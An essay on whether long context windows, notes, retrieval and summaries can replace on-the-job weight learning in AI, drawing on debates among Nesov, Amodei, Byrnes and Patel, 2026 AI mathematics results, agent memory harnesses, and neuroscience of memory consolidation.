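Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasts, thinks a context of 15 million tokens might be enough to learn a job. At 30,000 tokens a day, that is 500 days of reading, which is long enough for most people to become competent in a new job. A model with such a window could keep megabytes of its own observations about the job and take them all into account at once, without having to condense them into a short notes file. Storing the keys and values for that many tokens would take about two terabytes for a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B.

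### The case for longer contexts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a similar idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He places training between human evolution and human learning. A model starts as random numbers, whereas evolution gives a baby's brain a good deal of structure, so it isn't surprising that training takes trillions of words. He places in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. A million tokens can be worth days of human learning, and he thinks that broad training plus this ability "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center.

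His best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory that records most of what the job requires, whereas a video editor's knowledge of what an audience likes isn't in any file.

Amodei claimed only that AI could earn trillions of dollars without a single model that learns on the job. He also said that Anthropic was working on such a model, and gave it a good chance of success within a year or two. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2 quoted in Transformer, goes further and expects simply scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

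How much experience fits in a context window depends on what the window has to hold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an office worker reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 at the pace of speech. It rounds the total up to 100,000. For work on a computer screen, it assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each. The table applies these rates and Nesov's to three window sizes.

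| What the context records | 1 million tokens | 15 million | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only (30,000 a day) | 33 days | 500 days | 913 years |
| Reading and thinking (100,000 a day) | 10 days | 150 days | 274 years |
| Screenshots (500 a second) | 33 minutes | 8 hours | 231 days without a break |

Nesov's sum therefore works for a bookkeeper but fails for a video editor, unless the editor's harness discards nearly all the pictures.

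Epoch AI found that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, going from one million tokens to 15 million would take less than ten months. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window when Epoch AI wrote, and the windows of Anthropic's current models are no larger. Cost is one reason windows have not kept growing at that rate. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

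Hardware memory, at least, is becoming less of an obstacle. Nesov points out that most models were running on servers with about one terabyte of fast memory, while a newer Nvidia system has 14 and one planned for 2028 will have 147. If we ignore the space for the weights, the 14-terabyte system could hold seven contexts of 15 million tokens each for a model like Llama. A single context of ten billion tokens would fill nine of the 2028 systems.

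Models may not be able to use so much text, since the leading models of mid-2026 already had trouble with half a million tokens. Amodei suggests that accuracy falls when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. If so, more training at full length should help. Nesov adds that a context doesn't need to give perfect recall. It only needs to work as well as the memory of someone who read a textbook a year ago and still has the skills despite forgetting the words. This is reasonable, but skill seems to suffer in long contexts. In tests by Yen and colleagues, models became worse at learning patterns from the longest inputs.

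### Byrnes's argument that context isn't enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks longer contexts solve the wrong problem. He distinguishes information about what is going on from knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world. Notes and long contexts keep a model from losing information. His example of gaining knowledge is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started with random weights and became an expert by playing against itself. After a million games, it had learned new ways to evaluate positions, not just accumulated a longer record of past games. According to Byrnes, no system of notes could spare a 15-year-old the 20 years it takes to become a world expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

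These examples are persuasive, but both involve a learner who starts with very little. GPT-2 was bad at learning in context, and a teenager would struggle to follow an expert's notes. A physicist moving into a neighbouring field would learn much more from them. The relevant question is how much a model that already knows most of what people have written down can learn from its context.

Byrnes's next premise is that a fixed network can consider only a limited range of hypotheses. He compares it with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every process a computer could carry out. With enough data, this method would find the true process, but no real computer can run it. A trained transformer can only settle on the nearest process that its fixed weights can express. More context helps it choose but doesn't add any options, because under Bayes' rule data can only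 multiply the probability that a hypothesis already has, so one that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the importing firm's agent could think of only two rules, booking freight by invoice date and booking it by payment date. If it saw ten thousand bills booked by unloading date, it would learn only which of the two rules was less wrong.

One objection is that each pass through the network can write text for later passes to read. A fixed processor with enough writable memory can run any program that fits, which is how a laptop's chip runs programs its designers never thought of. Byrnes says his argument still holds if ten thousand passes of written reasoning replace one pass. That seems wrong as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it is more plausible as a practical claim, because training would have to produce a model that carries out a powerful learning method in its own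 notes.

The last premise concerns imitation. In 2013, DeepMind trained a program called a deep Q-network to play Atari games. Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches such a network learn the game Breakout through a million updates to its weights, and is trained to predict the network's moves. Its makers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep imitating the network, the transformer would have to get better at the game as the network did, using only the temporary activity inside it. Byrnes grants, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that in-context learning can imitate a few such updates, but he argues that the only practical way to find out what millions of them would produce is to carry them out.

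He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate an ordinary man called Joe both before and after he spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But it can't imitate the month of study itself, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field missing from its training data.

This premise is strongest against a model that has only learned to predict text. A model doesn't need to copy how someone else learns if it has an effective method of its own. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, whatever method it used. AI companies also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so can favour any use of the context that works. Nesov expects reinforcement learning to teach models to use very long contexts well. That would require practice on very long tasks, which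 is slow. Epoch AI warns that if a single run takes weeks, researchers will also wait weeks to learn whether a new training method is better.

### The unknown science and the sealed data centre

In the first of two thought experiments, Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook of a new science, wildly different from anything in the training data, into a model's context. He asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not".

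The closest real experiments used the Kalamang grammar and the invented rulebooks of *CL-bench*, and in both, models learned something but applied it unreliably. Those tests were far easier, since a model that knows hundreds of languages already has most of the concepts it needs for another. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests a better starting point, which is training a model only on texts written before 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity. A version closer to Byrnes's would give that model a modern physics textbook and then set it problems that the book doesn't solve.

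The second thought experiment takes Amodei's phrase literally. If we sealed a country of human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in, we would find new sciences and schools of philosophy when we opened it. Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed weights would produce anything similar, however long their contexts, though he is willing to believe that future models could match what the geniuses would do in one minute.

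Byrnes says his claim doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. It also doesn't rule out a system that gathers its own experience and regularly trains on it. He leaves open whether such a system would work, but says its lasting learning would come from the training code. So his argument wouldn't apply if the models in the sealed data centre were allowed to train their successors. He and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei's forecast was about money and power over a few years.

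### Connected ideas, unspoken skills and building blocks

A more specific reason to doubt that context is enough is that ideas affect one another. The importing firm's four hundred rules form 79,800 pairs. Attention can compare every token with every other, but comparing two rules is easier than working out what they imply together. An experienced bookkeeper has already worked out most of the combinations that matter, while a model given the rules in its context has to work them out on the spot.

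It doesn't have to do so every time, though. Epoch AI suggests "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses idle hours to connect new information with old and improve what it keeps in context. If one in every hundred pairs of rules mattered and each result took 50 tokens to write down, the results would fill 40,000 tokens, a small part of today's context windows. But there are also 10.6 million combinations of three rules, so the model would need to judge which were worth working out in advance, as an experienced person does.

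Another reason is that people can't put some skills into words. An essay by Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

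A context can also hold examples. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes giving the model a collection of Patel's past rewrites, since a few paragraphs of his style are enough for it to start helping. This fits Patel's own experience of writing essays with a model. Its suggestions were bad for roughly the first four paragraphs, but improved after he had replaced them with his own versions. The model lost the style when the session ended. His rewrites had conveyed something that he would have found hard to describe. It is less clear that examples can teach a skill that depends on trial and error, because they show the finished work without the attempts that led to it.

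Epoch AI also mentions that such skill could be stored in the key-value cache as trained numbers instead of as text. This would avoid the limits of language, but someone would have to run the training, so the model would no longer be learning just by reading.

Finally, new ideas build on earlier ones. Suppose each idea in a field is defined using three simpler ideas. An idea ten levels up would then take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 items to write out in the most basic terms. Mathematicians avoid this by treating a concept such as a group as a single thing, without going back to its definition each time. On this view, training combines ideas into single units that later ideas can build on, whereas a context just accumulates text.

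But text can pack ideas together too. A definition gives a name to a long description, and a proved theorem can stand in for its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new mathematical results in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. In a later session, the model can use any of those theorems without reading how it proved them. A new name shortens the text, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to use the idea. Training has already taught the model most of what it needs to use a term like "group". With a term invented yesterday, the model may run out of layers and have to write out several steps whenever the term comes up, and more if the definition contains other new terms. This makes it computationally demanding, though perhaps not impossible, to build up a long series of new ideas in context, each defined using earlier ones.

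### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. The ten results OpenAI published came from an internal version of Astra, and according to Willison (2026), no one had made progress on the main question of each problem for at least a decade. The company spent less than $2,000 on each result, though it didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

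The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes two of them. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that can't be approximated by rearrangements of finitely many objects. Gowers had heard this described as one of the most important open problems in group theory. The other concerned how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle in a single colour when every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours. The model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see a solution in his lifetime.

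Then, in September, an unreleased OpenAI model settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the model proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that this took 88 hours. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

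The models did this with fixed weights. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second for 88 hours would produce about 16 million tokens. That is slightly more than Nesov's 500 days of reading and far more than fits in a current context window, so the model, or a team of copies, probably had to decide which partial results to keep.

One of Byrnes's signs of real learning is the ability to work out things that the environment doesn't already show. Here, frozen models did this on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so they can do more than retrieve and rearrange information. This doesn't refute Byrnes's own position, since he was talking about a century, but a frozen model can clearly keep making real discoveries for longer than the minute he granted.

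### Were there any new concepts?

Some hard problems can be solved without a new concept. Patel attributes the results largely to persistence and to a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. The blogger dynomight (2026) reports in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but has raised dynomight's productivity by only about 50%. Dynomight explains that doing mathematics also includes thinking up theorems and reorganising results, and that AI is still bad at parts of the job.

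In August, Gowers noticed that models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. This is uncertain evidence that they have a talent for searching rather than for forming ideas. Gowers warns that the category of counterexamples has no clear boundary. With enough logical contortion, one can describe even Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, as a counterexample. The pattern is also weaker now, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes a claim about infinitely many numbers. And a counterexample may itself require a new idea. To find out whether a model forms ideas, one would have to look in its proofs for a notion that it introduced and then used again, preferably on a different problem.

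People also contributed more than the prompts suggest. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a staff member who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites this as a discovery made without expert prompting, but cautions that hidden expertise may have gone into choosing the problems, training the model and checking the solutions.

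The training matters most for the textbook thought experiment. These models had already been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, so their weights were unusually well prepared for the subject. We can infer little from their successes about how a model would handle a science that had nothing in common with its training data.

### Building on discoveries for years

The results of 2026 came from single projects that lasted hours or days. A field grows over decades, as each generation builds on the discoveries of the last. A frozen model could do the same by reading its own earlier papers, or a company could train a new model on them. In practice, companies keep releasing new models, and each can have earlier results in its training data. If a model in 2027 builds on the proofs of 2026, we won't know how much of its progress came from its context and how much from its weights.

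The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows that this is already hard to untangle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit for the construction to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

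Scientific American reports that Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of their approach so quickly. He had asked the company whether its model had been trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, according to the account quoted in *anaguma's Shortform*, an online thread begun in 2024. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It added that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. If OpenAI can't say whether an idea reached the model through training, outsiders can't use the result to measure what the model learned while working.

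A cleaner test would be a small version of the sealed data centre. Researchers could have two copies of a model work in a new area for a year, with every paper, definition and failed attempt available to both. They would freeze one copy's weights and retrain the other every month. If the frozen copy kept pace, context would be enough for at least a year of cumulative research. If it fell further behind each month, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's view that new ideas have to enter the weights before a model can build on them freely.

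### How Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

In June 2025, Patel was the best-known advocate of the view that AI would remain limited until it could learn on the job. He subtitled the essay with the saxophone lesson "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck." He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks, such as choosing clips. It bothered him more that he couldn't help them improve the way he could help a human editor. He wrote that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person.

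Two replies to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay anticipated much of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that humans had a special way of learning that models lacked. He argued that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does, but that models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples. He thought some simple extra training would probably be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up the research needed to solve the problem.

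Patel held to his view for some time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) asked why AI companies were paying to train models to use browsers and Excel if a humanlike learner was close, since such a learner could pick up these skills at work. In February, he pressed Amodei on when an AI could match an editor who had worked with Patel for six months, and Amodei's hunch was one to three years. Patel later said that at one point earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

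On 13 November 2026, he said he now expected it by 2030. Progress in mathematics had persuaded him that models can solve almost any well-defined problem whose answers are easy to check, and he argues that AI research consists largely of such problems. Researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model without inventing a new theory. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February.

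Patel hasn't changed his mind about what current models lack. Eleven days later, in the discussion of objections, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor, and that missing learning abilities made models less productive. He used to think that AI would have to learn on the job before it could transform the world, but now he expects models without that ability to automate AI research, which would then produce systems as generally capable as people. This is close to Kokotajlo's reply of June 2025. Patel's shorter timeline is no evidence that a long context can replace learning in the weights, since it relies on AI researchers finding whatever is missing.

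## How much can notes, retrieval and summaries carry between sessions?

For now, AI companies make up for fixed weights by saving text during one session and putting some of it back into the model's context later. There are four common ways of doing this, and each can lose information.

| Method | What goes in, and when | How the model finds it again | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Software stores documents in short passages, usually in advance | A search picks the passages closest to the question | Passages the search misses |
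| Memory files | The model takes notes as it works | It reads an index first, then opens other files by name | Anything it didn't note or filed under an unhelpful name |
| Skill files | A person or a model writes out a procedure | The model opens the file when a task seems to call for it | Procedures it doesn't recognise as relevant |
| Compaction | A model summarises the session when it gets long | The summary stays in the context | Details the summary leaves out |

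Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the question *q* and scores each passage *p* by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = q·p / (|q| |p|)

The retrieval system then puts the few best matches into the context. If the importing firm's agent searches for "freight bill, Halvorsen", it will probably find the note about unloading dates. A search for "customs duty" might miss that note, even though the same accounting concept applies.

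### What current assistants do

A developer who turns on Claude's memory tool gives the model a folder of files. According to Anthropic's developer page *Memory tool*, Claude automatically receives an instruction to look in the folder before doing anything else, to record its progress there, and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. Claude first gets a list of file names and sizes, and can then send requests to open, create, edit, rename or delete files. The developer's software carries out each request, so the developer controls where the notes are stored and can check them.

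For long software projects, Anthropic recommends a progress log in which Claude marks a feature as complete only after testing it end to end. It also recommends deleting files that nobody has opened for a long time. That would be risky for a bookkeeper, who may need the year-end closing rules only once a year.

Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, uses two kinds of notes. People write instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes on what it judges will be useful later. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session starts with the project's main CLAUDE.md in full, but with only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's own index, whichever comes first. Claude opens its more detailed files when it needs them. If the importing firm's four hundred rules were in that index, one per line, Claude would start each session without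 half of them.

Anthropic suggests moving longer procedures into skill files, which load only when the user asks for one or Claude decides it applies. A skill for badly scanned freight bills could list the places where carriers usually print the unloading date. Claude treats instructions and notes as context and may not follow them. If two rules conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily.

AWS's *Compaction* describes how compaction works for Claude on Amazon's cloud service. When a conversation passes a set length, Claude writes a summary and continues its reply from there. On later requests, the software drops everything before the summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the last few messages word for word, or write their own instructions if the standard summary leaves out something they need. When the conversation gets long again, Claude summarises the summary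 too, so a detail kept in the first summary can still be lost in the second.

OpenAI stores the compacted history in an encrypted form that people aren't meant to interpret. If the freight rule dropped out of it, the accountant couldn't tell until a bill was wrong. One precaution is to save important material elsewhere before compaction, and software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can warn a model to do this. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

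Deciding what to write is hard in all these systems because the model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't already know and how that copy will understand the note. Companies could train models to do this by having them write notes after a task and rewarding them for how well new sessions do with those notes. Some of those sessions should involve unrelated tasks, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

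### Storing concepts instead of solutions

A saved solution helps most when the same problem comes up again. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) tried saving concepts instead in *ARCMEMO*. They used ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 in which each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids and the player has to find the rule that turns the first grid into the second. One solution might involve counting objects, sorting them and drawing them as columns. Saving these steps as three separate concepts, rather than as a single note, could make them easier to reuse in many other puzzles, such as one that requires only sorting.

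In the more successful of two designs, each concept resembles a function in a computer program. It has a name, a description, hints about when it is relevant, and parameters for the parts that vary. The concept for sorting objects takes the sorting rule as a parameter, so it could cover sorting by size as well as by colour.

To add to the memory, a model rewrites a solution as pseudocode, an outline of the steps, because it otherwise tends to record trivial programming details. It then reads a short version of the existing concepts and adds new ones or revises old ones. When a new puzzle arrives, a reasoning model picks the concepts whose hints seem to fit and looks for others that could fill in their parameters. Only the concepts it selects go into the context.

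With OpenAI's o4-mini, this raised the score on 100 puzzles from 55.17% to 59.33%. The model is long out of date, and the gain was only a little larger than the standard deviation of the original score (3.18 points). More interestingly, the gain depended on selecting which concepts to include. When Ho and colleagues put every concept into the context, the score went back to 55.17%.

Ordinary embedding search lowered the score from 26% to 22% in an early test that used a looser note format and a different model. The search favoured notes that shared words with the puzzle description, and it kept returning a few very general notes. On a set of just ten puzzles, the most detailed notes helped most, but detailed notes are harder to match to a new situation.

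The experiment provides less evidence about learning from experience, because the memory behind the 59.33% came from solutions that people had written to 160 other puzzles, and it stayed fixed during the test. When the researchers let the simpler version of the memory grow from the model's own solutions, the score didn't improve on the first try, but after two retries it was 70% instead of 67.67%. Retries also cut the better memory's advantage from 4.2 points to 1.8, probably because the model had more chances to rediscover the same ideas.

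### A harness that the model can edit

In Karten's *Continual Harness*, the model can rewrite its standing instructions, save memories, write skills as small Python programs, and set up subagents to handle part of the job in a separate context. At regular intervals, and whenever the player finishes a level or loses, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the game and revises all four. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed).

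In mid-2026, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of $774. Hermes, another harness with memory and skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes finished 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64, but on those levels it averaged 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. A level's score falls with the square of that ratio, so a level at 1.48 times the baseline scores 46% and one at 15.3 times scores 0.4%. Continual Harness also stopped playing once a level took more than five times the baseline, which kept its average down. This had little effect on its score, because levels that slow score less than 4%.

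Saved skills seem to have mattered most. They produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions, and over 80% in some of its best games. Hermes, by contrast, kept writing similar programs and throwing them away. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran one-off code and only about 13 saved a skill or a memory. The Refiner probably helped too. In the game lp85, it wrote most of the early memories, and the model later cleared levels in far fewer actions. But these figures only measure how often the model used each part. Karten reports no test with a part removed, so we don't know how much each part contributed to the score.

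Each game also began with an empty memory, so the result is evidence only that saved skills help during a long game. Tests over many sessions, such as EBR-bench and AgentCL, are needed to show whether lessons carry over to later tasks.

### Fifty days of notes

How long could an agent keep adding notes before it ran out of room? Suppose it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each one. If it needs half of a million-token window for the work itself, the other half will last

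500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then, the developer may have released a better model, which could read the old notes, shorten them and continue the work. If this worked every time, a company's agents could keep what they had learned indefinitely without any weight updates during deployment. General ability would improve through the ordinary training of new models.

The estimate of 1,000 tokens per task is probably too high. After a month of similar invoices, there would be little new to write, and many notes could be one line pointing to a longer file. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

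Shortening the notes is more of a problem. If the new model halved them, they would still take up 250,000 tokens, and the remaining space would fill in 25 days. A window of 1.5 million tokens would solve this, provided a new model arrived every 50 days and halved the notes each time. But each new model would also halve the oldest notes again. After a year, or seven releases, 1,000 tokens about a task from the first week would have shrunk to about eight, roughly enough for "Freight: book by unloading date" but not for an exception such as the ship that took two days to unload. A model that edited well would cut duplicates first and keep the exceptions, but it would have to predict which exceptions would matter.

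The calculation also holds only if a model works well with 500,000 tokens of notes in its context. Leading models of mid-2026 had trouble with inputs of about that length, and Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Claude Code loads 25 kilobytes from its own index, which is about 6,000 tokens, less than one day's notes at the assumed rate. Today's assistants therefore keep most of their notes outside the context window, on disk, where space is practically unlimited and the difficulty is finding the right note.

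### A store of 29,511 theorems

The best example of agents building on an external store is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had written out every step in a form a computer could check, and mathematicians expected this to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, using the proof-checking language Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced about six billion tokens of output. That is six thousand times what fits in a million-token window, so no agent could have had more than a tiny part of the work in its context at once.

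Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a shared platform (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Each entry consists of a formal statement and a plain-language description, which agents can search. Nobody can change the statement once it is posted, and its proof is stored separately. An agent can show that a hard theorem follows from several easier ones, even if those are still unproved. Other agents can then work on the easier theorems, and once all of those are proved, the platform marks the hard theorem as proved.

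Earlier work sometimes helped unexpectedly. On the tenth day of the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent took a little over two hours to finish a step that had been estimated to take weeks, mostly because one of its previous proofs already contained the hard part.

Free-form notes couldn't have supported a structure this large. Suppose a conclusion depended on 29,511 notes, the number of theorems in the final proof, and each note had a 99.99% chance of being right. The chance that all were right would be 0.9999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about 5%. Lean prevents errors from accumulating by checking every proof. It also checks each use of a theorem, so an agent can't apply one without meeting its conditions. The note "Freight: book by unloading date" includes no conditions, and an agent might apply it to goods that never came by ship. The note could also become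 wrong if the firm changed its accounting policy, a problem that theorems don't have.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their intended meaning. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. They caught several false ones, including one that had already passed a review. Such mistakes could waste time but couldn't make the final result wrong, because people had set the statement of Fermat's theorem at the start and the other statements were only steps toward proving it.

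The agents accumulated a great deal of knowledge but did not organise it into a good library. By Claude's own assessment, about two-fifths of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how agents should search such a large and growing collection.

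### Wrong notes and notes nobody looks for

A frozen model can build on thousands of results that don't fit in its context, but most jobs have nothing like Lean to check what goes into the store. Suppose that after its first correction the importing firm's agent had written "Ignore the dates on invoices". It would then misdate the legal fees as well, and the note would carry into every new session a misunderstanding that clearing the context would have removed. The agent might even take its own wrong entries as evidence that the note was right.

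Ho and colleagues therefore assume that their system gets some feedback, such as whether a solution passes a test, before it saves anything. Newer systems also try to repair notes. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from Meta, describes a harness that reviews what happened in each task afterward and revises the notes the model used. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes accepting a change to the harness only if it improves current performance and older tasks still succeed. These methods work best when the agent soon finds out whether it was right, but a bookkeeping agent may not find out until an audit a year later.

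Correct notes can also distract the model. If a bill involves six of the firm's four hundred rules, the other 394 are irrelevant. In the ArcMemo experiments, memory tended to make the model write more. Ho and colleagues think this is because it explored more hypotheses.

A note that the model doesn't know it needs is harder to deal with. Without the freight rule in its context, the agent would see a date on the invoice and use it. Nothing would seem to be missing, so it would have no reason to search. A rule trained into the weights or an adapter can affect the answer without a search. Software can partly solve the problem by loading notes automatically. Claude Code can load certain rules whenever Claude opens a matching file, and the firm could do the same for freight bills. But somebody has to foresee the connection, whereas an accountant seeing a customs bill for the first time might think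 of the freight rule even if nobody had written down that it was relevant.

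## What is memory consolidation, and which parts of it do AI systems lack?

Memory consolidation is the change from remembering a particular event to knowing the general idea behind it. In the first week at a firm, an accountant might remember only a particular correction on one customs bill. Years later, the accountant may have forgotten that correction, but remembers the freight rule behind it without looking it up, and the rule affects how they read every bill. Much of what neuroscientists know about consolidation began with the side effects of one operation.

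### What Henry Molaison lost

On 1 September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure deep inside each lobe. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the result. In April 1955, Molaison gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored only 67 on a memory scale where 100 is average. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was even if he had used it the day before. Patients like him could hold on to a three-figure number for several minutes if nothing distracted them, but forgot it as soon as their attention moved to something else.

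Molaison had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation, including the death of a favourite uncle, while his early memories seemed intact. This suggests that new memories depend on the hippocampus for a time and that old ones depend on it less or not at all. Other patients' results also implicated the hippocampus. Of the nine who had tissue removed on both sides of the brain, only one had no memory loss, a woman whose hippocampus Scoville had left alone.

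McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, cite three animal experiments in which a longer wait between learning something and losing the hippocampus improved recall. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning did no better than chance, while those that lost it later did much better. Something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus during the wait. This rules out the simpler explanation that the brain makes two copies of each memory at the start, one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and one elsewhere that fades slowly. Both copies would only get weaker, so a longer wait could never improve recall.

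### A fast store that teaches a slow one

McClelland and colleagues explain memory consolidation with the theory of complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed record of each episode. Each record uses few neurons, so even the records of similar episodes overlap little. Later, when the person recalls the episode, rests or sleeps, the hippocampus reactivates the original pattern in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. What many episodes have in common builds up over time, while details specific to one episode tend to disappear, because the hippocampal record may fade before the neocortex has learned them. The process can be very slow, since some patients with severe damage to the hippocampus lost memories from as far back as 15 years before the damage.

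Researchers had seen replay in rats. They recorded 50 to 100 neurons in the hippocampus while a rat explored, and found that neurons that had fired together did so again when the rat slept afterwards. This pattern hadn't been there during sleep before the exploration. In 1995, there was little direct evidence that replay changed the neocortex. Later experiments support a role for sleep. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (Park and Kaang, 2026) reports that disrupting the coordination of two sleep rhythms, one of them from the hippocampus, impaired both recent and old fear memories.

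A simple learning rule shows why a brain would need two speeds. Suppose that the importing firm's agent has to learn how often carriers print the unloading date on the second page. Let *x* be 1 for a bill that does and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *w* be the current estimate. After each bill,

w ← w + ε(x − w)

where the learning rate *ε* lies between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 1, *w* records the last bill perfectly but contains nothing about bills in general. If *ε* is 0.01 and the true share is 70%, *w* settles near 0.7 and typically stays within about three percentage points of it. But a single bill then moves it by less than one point, so the estimate can't preserve any particular bill. No value of *ε* does both jobs well, whereas a fast store and a slow store together can.

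### The penguin problem

McClelland and colleagues tested the argument on a small neural network, originally built by the psychologist David Rumelhart, that learned facts about plants and animals. After 500 passes through the facts, it represented similar things in similar ways, although the training data didn't specify which things were similar. They then added a single fact about sparrows, that a sparrow is a bird, and trained the network on it mixed with the old facts. Afterward, the network could answer questions about what a sparrow can do.

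They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but it also began to answer that all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, could swim and couldn't fly. This happened to improve its answers about fish slightly. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, it needed far more presentations of the penguin to learn it, but the training did almost no damage to what it already knew.

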